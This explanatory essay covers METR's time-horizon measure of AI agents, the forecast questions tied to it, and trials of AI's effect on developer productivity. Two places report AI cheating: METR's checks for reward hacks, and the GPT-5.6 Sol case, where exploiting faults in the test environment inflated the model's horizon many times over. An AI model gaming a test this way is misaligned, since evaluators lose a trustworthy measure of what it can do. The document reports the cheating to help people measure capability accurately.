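METR grades a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. This is less likely to change from year to year than the price of a freelance job, which depends on the market as well as the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach along with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

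Human time also puts very different tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no benchmark has questions easy enough for GPT-2, released in 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. METR could compare the two by combining several sets of tasks and ordering them all by human time. METR's announcement of the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), offered some evidence that this order is meaningful, reporting that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. It suggested that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps.

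### Timing people and testing models

The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest were 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds. The longer ones came from RE-Bench and another collection, HCAST. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems would be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them. A long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

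METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the professionals could earn extra for speed or success. They failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or did not finish within eight hours.

For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. If a fourth person gives up, the length is still two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

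METR first runs the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical problems. The agent then attempts each task in a larger set six times, within limits on tokens and time. Some runs pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR looks for these "reward hacks" with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles their scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

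### From success rates to a horizon

Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the relationship between the chance of success and the logarithm of human time. Let *t* be the human time for a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The predicted chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

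The fit finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the last term is 1 and the chance is 50%. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^β has to be 1/4, so the two horizons have a simple relationship:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 4^(1/β)

For Opus 4.5, the ratio is 289 minutes to 27, or 10.7. This gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585. The two published numbers therefore determine the whole curve:

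| Human time for the task | Predicted chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is shallow, with the odds of success falling by only a third each time the task length doubles. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 25 minutes, which is half the 50% horizon.

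In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that a metric based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. The shallow slope gives his objection some support. A user who needed Opus 4.5 to succeed four times out of five could have trusted it only with tasks of about half an hour, even though its 50% time horizon was nearly five hours.

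METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the trend does not depend on using the 50% threshold. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The seven seconds in the table is extrapolated from the formula, not measured.

### What a horizon does not mean

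The hours in a five-hour horizon are human working time, not the time a model spends. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A five-hour time horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every five-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can often predict the result better than by using the curve.

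A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot do everything that an employee does in a working day. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also timed people who were new to each task. It compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would need much longer than someone familiar with the project.

### Changes to the suite

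METR has revised its task suite as models improved. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks that determined the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so measuring stronger models required longer tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. However, METR had human completion times for only five of those 31.

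The new suite changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 56% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs, with a relatively small contribution from new testing software. Older sources still give the earlier estimates. For example, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's developers, gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes.

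On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve, much as the prior guess does in Zheng and colleagues' method for estimating Codeforces ratings. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If a penalty makes the curve too flat for a model that passes most of the suite, the curve falls to 50% at too long a task length, which would explain why recent models were affected. If horizons double every three months, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress, so it matters more for a question about an exact horizon than for one about the year models will reach a given horizon.

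### Too few long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that the best models failed. It estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 89 days, that interval covers 11 months of progress. Rein, the METR researcher in the AXRP interview, warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

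A simplified example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose the curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's, and its position depends only on ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. A model that solves five of them has a 16-hour horizon. Solving six would double the horizon to 32 hours, and solving four would halve it to 8. The real calculation uses the whole suite, but the shorter tasks do little to narrow the interval once a model solves nearly all of them.

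In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus thinks this problem is exaggerated, because the tasks are still long enough to measure horizons at 80% or 95% success. He is right about the 80% horizon, which Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads off METR's chart as about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, well within the range of the tasks. But METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it has too few very short tasks, and that shortage would also affect a 95% horizon.

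Some analysts have tried to work around the limit by estimating horizons from other measures. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He also describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd's estimate relies on Anthropic's internal version of the index and on the assumption that the old relationship between index and horizon still holds for tasks longer than those METR could use to check it.

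METR responded by building harder tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with a new task set called TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, TH2 includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

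Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Timing three people on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. Estimating the times takes much less work, but a systematic error in the estimates would affect the tasks that determine the strongest models' horizons.

### How fast horizons double

To estimate the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. For example, using just two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the January suite, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. This 5.3-fold increase is about 2.4 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 3.7 months.

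The result depends on which models the fit includes. The March 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019. With the January 2026 suite, METR got these estimates:

| Models included | Doubling time | Equivalent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A 12-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 44 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 206 hours at the fastest. A forecaster's choice of starting year can therefore affect the forecast more than the noise in any single measurement does.

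The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the growth rate between the two faster estimates, compared with about threefold annual growth before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget and can no longer grow faster than the rest. The spring 2026 measurements can't show whether this slowdown has begun, because the leading models were already at the limit of what the task suite could measure.

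The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are natural targets for reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

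### Who the human baseliners were

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes the people it timed as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. So they were not typical workers, though METR set out to measure skilled people. If they were faster than most professionals, the horizons are too short by the standard of most professionals.

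The people METR timed were unfamiliar with the tasks, so their times are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job, as METR acknowledges. Naam cites estimates that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. At ten times the speed, a five-hour task would take half an hour.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR's analysis treats each task's length as exactly known, even if it comes from a few attempts or a guess. The reanalysis carried this uncertainty through to the final numbers and produced these results:

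- The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people cannot finish is harder than the successful times suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

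The last result makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long, but the trend's doubling time stays the same.

An error that varies with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. Overestimating the length of the long tasks that nobody timed would have the opposite effect. The reanalysis is a forum post whose author used AI to write nearly all the code, but the code is public, so others can check the results.

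### Does the curve fit?

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He combined item-response theory, which infers a task's difficulty from which systems solve it, with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

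Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose at a fairly steady rate outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizon estimates also predicted success better than METR's under proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities.

Lee gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes and o1's as 40, so most of the growth between March 2023 and December 2024 was in the range where difficulty barely changes. A trend that includes those models may make AI progress look faster than it was. Growth since then can't be explained by that range, because the leading models' horizons were already above 30 minutes.

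METR separately fits an exponential curve to the trend across models. It cites its 2025 paper, in which an exponential fitted the data through March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a particular date. METR rejects an S-shaped trend because growth has not slowed, and without a slowdown, small differences in the data could produce very different ceilings. This is a reasonable argument against predicting a plateau too early, but a less convincing one for a single rate of growth, since METR's later estimate of the growth rate for models since 2024 is more than twice its estimate for the whole period.

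### Clean tasks and automatic scoring

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences.

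METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Horizons were similarly lower when maintainers reviewed SWE-bench patches. But METR also found roughly exponential growth in other domains, although the horizon lengths differed. This supports using the horizon to track the pace of progress, even if it's a poor guide to how much of a real job a model can do.

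The trend might still differ for work that depends on judgement. METR's November update included two kinds of task that matter for automating AI research: designing new evaluations of AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments. Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

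These results show improvement on at least one open-ended task, but two ratings a year apart are too few to establish a doubling time. Agents also appear less capable on real research work than on METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

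## Resolving a forecast question on a time horizon

METR publishes time horizons at irregular intervals and sometimes revises them, which complicates forecast questions that depend on its results. Several such questions covered 2026 and differed in the success rate they specified, their deadline and how they treated new tasks.

Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has 18 thresholds, from 6 to 50 hours. Each resolves YES if METR measures a 50% horizon longer than the threshold for any AI system by the end of the year. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers only models released by 31 August but gives METR two more months to measure them. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* concerns the 80% horizon and resolves the same way as a Metaculus question.

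AI Digest asked for the doubling time in its 2026 survey, and Manifold hosts a market on the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 and for the year a model would reach eight hours.

| Question | Forecast | Latest relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% horizon in 2026 (Manifold) | Median between 20 and 21 hours on 1 February | About a work week, reported in November |
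| Longest 50% horizon for models released by 31 August (Manifold) | 36% on 12 to 16 hours and 21% on anything longer, on 7 February | At least 16 hours, published in May |
| An 80% horizon of 3 hours in 2026 (Metaculus) | 86% on Manifold's copy on 19 April | 3 hours 6 minutes, published on 8 May |
| Doubling time in 2026 (AI Digest) | 53% on less than 4 months, on Manifold on 8 March | 3.6 months, reported in November |
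| Longest 80% horizon in 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes, published on 8 May |
| Year of an 8-hour 80% horizon (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | 3 hours 6 minutes, published on 8 May |

### What METR's results have settled

The Metaculus question is the easiest to settle. Its criteria, as Manifold summarizes them, require only that METR estimate a horizon of at least three hours during 2026. METR's published 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, meets that requirement, though six minutes is a tiny margin for such a noisy measurement. Before the result, one trader on Manifold was ready to bet on N/A, thinking METR might abandon the measure because its tasks had become too easy.

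The same result came close to the panel's year-end forecasts while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers. The longest 80% horizon had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The panel's two forecasts also imply different rates of progress. Growth from 1.5 hours to the experts' median of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, a model would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median forecast was 2030. Some experts may have expected progress to slow, and medians of separate questions need not be consistent.

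METR's November update probably settles most of Manifold's thresholds for 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it passes every threshold up to the 36-hour one, which traders had given an 18% chance in February. The 40-hour threshold would depend on the exact figure, which a resolver should take from the update by Kinniment and colleagues rather than from a rounded, third-hand account.

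The effect on the panel's questions is less certain. On METR's original tasks, the 50% horizon was 10.7 times the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 5.2 times for Mythos Preview. Applying these ratios to a 40-hour horizon gives an 80% horizon of between 3.7 and 7.8 hours. Any value in that range would exceed all three medians for 2026 but fall short of eight hours. This estimate is rough because the new tasks may produce a different ratio.

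Ajeya Cotra of METR also underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) recounts her January forecast for the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In early March, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. A horizon of one work week would be near the top of her January range and well below her March guess.

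### METR staff's own doubts

In late 2025, when the longest published horizon was under three hours, someone polled METR staff on what the 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. According to comments on Manifold, 12 respondents put an average 68% chance on a horizon above 16 hours, and ten put an average 29% chance on one above 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers, and the pollster thought the group might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

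These probabilities assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable measure. Respondents gave only about a 60% chance that the question would resolve unambiguously. The main concern was that METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and might fail to build more.

That doubt greatly changes some forecasts. If 68% is the chance of passing 16 hours given a comparable measure, and the chance of having one is 60%, the chance of both is about 41%. Manifold's threshold market has no rule for annulling the market if METR stops publishing, so a trader who shared the staff's views should have priced the 16-hour threshold closer to 41% than to 68%. If the market did have such a rule, 68% would be the right price, because traders would get their mana back.

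METR did publish new horizons in November. Whether they are comparable to the old ones is a separate problem, especially for questions about growth.

### Calculating the doubling time

The rule for AI Digest's question uses only "frontier" models, meaning those that set a new record for the time horizon when they were released. A trader on Manifold set out the calculation:

1. Take the frontier models from the 12 months ending with the latest frontier release.
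2. Fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, using ordinary least squares.
3. Divide ln 2, which is about 0.693, by the slope of the line.

The 12 months may not end on 31 December. For example, if METR had published nothing after Opus 4.6, the calculation would have used the seven frontier models from the year before that model's release and given 3.7 months.

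Two invented series show why the first and last values are not enough. Each has five frontier models released three months apart, with horizons in hours:

| Series | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 3.75 months |
| B | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 32 | 4.75 months |

Both series rise from 4 hours to 32 in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. But the fitted line also depends on the models in between. In series A, the horizon quadruples between months 3 and 9, and the slope is 0.185 per month. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by that slope gives a doubling time of 3.75 months. In series B, the horizon barely rises over the same period, and the slope is 0.146, which gives 4.75 months. Each answer on Manifold covers half a month, so the question would resolve differently for the two series, and in neither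 case to the answer that contains four months.

Revising an old model's estimated horizon can also change the result. Suppose the first model in series B came out in late 2025, and METR later raises its estimated horizon from 4 hours to 5. The doubling time rises from 4.75 months to 5.3, even if the estimates for the 2026 models stay the same, because the series now shows less growth over the same period.

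This happened on a smaller scale in January, when METR's new suite raised Opus 4.5's horizon by 11%. One trader calculated that a three-month doubling time would now require a model with a horizon of about 85 hours by late November. The earlier figure would have required 77 hours.

### When METR changes its tasks

METR's new tasks can change the apparent speed of progress. With the January suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). Time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for recent models rose. Someone using the old suite to forecast the next doubling time would have started from a figure about 20 days longer than the new suite gives.

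The successor clause for AI Digest's question requires comparable difficulty at each task length. Even the January revision might fail a strict reading of this requirement, because METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The November suite differs more, so the resolver has more to judge. The August market would resolve N/A if METR stopped publishing a headline result and its new evaluations were hard to compare with those from mid-2025.

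Neither clause covers the case where METR measures only some models on the new tasks. In January it re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models on the old list. If a regression used old-suite horizons for 2025 and new-suite horizons for 2026, part of the slope would come from the change of tasks. A better clause for a doubling-time question would be: "Use the newest suite on which METR has measured at least four of the relevant frontier models, and take every horizon from that suite."

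The meaning of task length could change as well. Cotra argues that people can split a month-long software project into parts more easily than a one-hour bug fix. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need. A project that takes one person six months might take a team two months, so the horizon of a model that could just complete it would fall from six months to two under the new definition. Question writers can avoid this ambiguity by defining task length as the working time of one skilled person.

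Corrections are a particular problem for questions that can resolve early. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered it to about 12 hours in a correction on 3 March. Manifold's threshold market allows early resolution, so its creator could have resolved the 14-hour threshold as YES in February, based on a figure that METR withdrew two weeks later. The criteria should either use the values on METR's page on the closing date or state that a threshold, once passed, still counts after a correction.

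### Wide intervals and lower bounds

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. It contained all 18 of Manifold's thresholds and overlapped all six bands in the August market. The measurement therefore could not establish which answer was true, even though METR's central estimate matched one.

The simplest remedy is to state that the central estimate decides the question, regardless of its interval. A writer who wants stronger evidence could require the lower end of the interval to pass the threshold, but that is a very different question. By that standard, Opus 4.6 would not have passed even the six-hour threshold.

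Wider gaps between answers also make it less likely that noise determines the result. Manifold's thresholds at 20 and 21 hours are 5% apart, which is about nine days of progress if horizons double every four months. Thresholds could instead be half a doubling apart, such as 8, 11, 16, 23 and 32 hours.

Questions that ask for a doubling time still have this problem. Doubling times were far more stable than horizons in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but a 10% change in a four-month doubling time is 0.4 months, nearly the width of one of Manifold's answer ranges.

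METR's result for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is a lower bound, so it does not establish that the horizon is more than 16 hours, as Manifold's 16-hour threshold requires. In the August market, the result fits both the band from 16 to 24 hours and the band above it. Traders had given these bands 16% and 5%, so a good deal of mana could depend on how the market's creator interprets "at least".

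The doubling-time rule needs a specific time horizon for every model. If the last model in series B had a true horizon of 32 hours but METR could report only "at least 16 hours", entering 16 hours would raise the calculated doubling time from 4.75 months to 6.9 months.

A question about thresholds could include this clause: "A lower bound settles every threshold below it. The others stay open for six months in case METR publishes a central estimate, and are annulled if it doesn't." For a question about doubling time, it would be safer to exclude any model with only a lower bound and to annul the question if fewer than four models remain.

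### Missing and late results

METR does not evaluate every leading model and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones. On 13 August, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. Manifold's threshold market includes the words "as measured by METR", which exclude any model METR has not measured. A trader who believes an unmeasured model has a 50-hour horizon still has to estimate the chance that METR will test it.

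A missing model can affect the doubling time even if it is not the most capable of the year. In series B, leaving out the model with the 10-hour horizon reduces the doubling time from 4.75 months to 4.2, while the longest horizon stays at 32 hours. The survey's rule gives the resolver no way to fill such a gap. It could have set a minimum number of models and named a second source, or specified that the calculation would use whatever METR had published.

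Even when METR tests a model, the result may arrive after the deadline. Suppose a developer releases a model on 20 December 2026 and METR publishes its horizon in late January. The result would not count toward the threshold market or the Metaculus question, because both depend on what METR measures or estimates during 2026. Lifland could still count it toward the doubling-time question if late testing gave the model no unfair advantage, such as a scaffold that did not exist in 2026.

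The August market's buffer is a more predictable solution, but it was too short. It ended on 31 October, 20 days before METR published its update, so a new horizon for a model released in August would have come too late to count. A question writer can reduce this risk by setting one deadline for a model's release and another, perhaps six months later, for METR's result, though the question may then take longer to resolve.

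### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also thinks that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

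The measured time horizon is lowest when cheating runs count as failures, highest when they count as successes, and in between when they are left out. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

The answers depend on the treatment. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol passes only the first three of Manifold's 18 thresholds and falls in the August market's 8-to-12-hour band. Because 11.3 hours is below Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the model sets no record and the doubling-time calculation excludes it. At 71 hours, it passes every threshold, falls in the August market's top band and enters the doubling-time calculation as a frontier model, which makes the fitted line much steeper. The figure of "more than 270 hours" gives the same results for the thresholds and the August market, but it is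 a lower bound, so the regression has no definite value to use.

The wording of the existing questions does not resolve the conflict, because someone could argue that METR "measured" all three values. The August market's "headline" rule is better, but it works only if METR presents one figure as the headline. As of 13 August, the update log on METR's main time horizon page had no entry after 8 May, so a question resolved only from that page would have excluded the model.

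A question writer could restrict the source in this way and add a scoring rule: "If METR publishes several values for one model, use the value that counts detected cheating as failure." This rule may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But excluding the runs could overstate its ability, because a model may cheat most on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Treating the runs as successes would count work the model did not do. Under the scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of 11.3 hours, which changes neither the longest 50% horizon nor the doubling time.

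## Developer productivity trials and other measures of real work

Time horizons describe tasks that a model does alone, but most programmers use AI as an assistant. Productivity trials measure how that assistance changes the time their work takes. In 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down on their own projects. When it tried to repeat the trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Forecasters interested in real work therefore also look at surveys, records of output and AI companies' reports about their own staff.

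### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

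The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

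They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The result is a percentage change in time:

S = (expected time with AI) / (expected time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the analysis corrected for this using the developers' own time estimates.

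The uplift is 1 / (1 + S). For this trial it was 1 / 1.19, or 0.84, so developers worked at 84% of their normal speed.

Neither the developers nor the outside experts expected this result. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists, who predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

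The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. When using AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues therefore caution that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might see a large speedup.

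### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The table adds the uplift each estimate implies.

| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
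| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The result for returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

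As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Timing the work was also a problem because developers running several agents often worked on something else while they waited.

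A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates that the speedup might be as large as 20% after allowing for the missing developers and tasks, compared with an overall estimate of 6% from the trial. Its author chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and does not present 20% as a best guess.

Other writers have misreported the second trial in opposite ways. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that claimed the trial had found an 18% productivity boost, even though METR considered the data too compromised to support a reliable figure. For the original developers, the first trial estimated a 19% slowdown and the second an 18% speedup, a difference of 37 percentage points. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) nevertheless describes their result as essentially unchanged, apparently because the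 two numbers look similar.

### A forecast question on the second trial

After the first trial, traders on Manifold could bet on the result of the second in *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers*. The options ranged from a speedup of more than 5% to a slowdown of more than 20%, with five-point bands in between. At one point the market had only four traders.

METR's results fit two answers. The estimate for returning developers, −18%, falls in the band for speedups of more than 5%, while the estimate for new developers, −4%, falls in the next band. The overall speedup of 6% is in the first band by only one percentage point.

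The criteria require an official METR figure directly comparable with the original +19%, or else an answer of N/A. METR did not endorse either group's estimate as comparable, and it warned that its central estimate was probably a poor proxy for the real effect. The rules therefore point to N/A, although someone who had read only the headlines might expect a speedup answer. The question writer could have avoided this problem by specifying a group of developers and how to resolve the question if the researchers distrusted their own result.

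A related Manifold market gave a 61% chance that a randomized trial would "find" before 2027 that AI improves experienced open-source developers' productivity. Without a definition of "find", a resolver could count the −18% in the same results as a finding, or reject it because the interval extends to +9%.

Questions about uplift also have few trials to draw on. METR notes that, apart from its own two, the most relevant experiments mostly took place in 2024 or earlier. The tools also change during a trial. More developers switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, so a single average can combine quite different ways of working.

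METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop them from picking tasks to suit the trial. But more people would probably refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise for the same number of developers.

### From a faster task to a faster job

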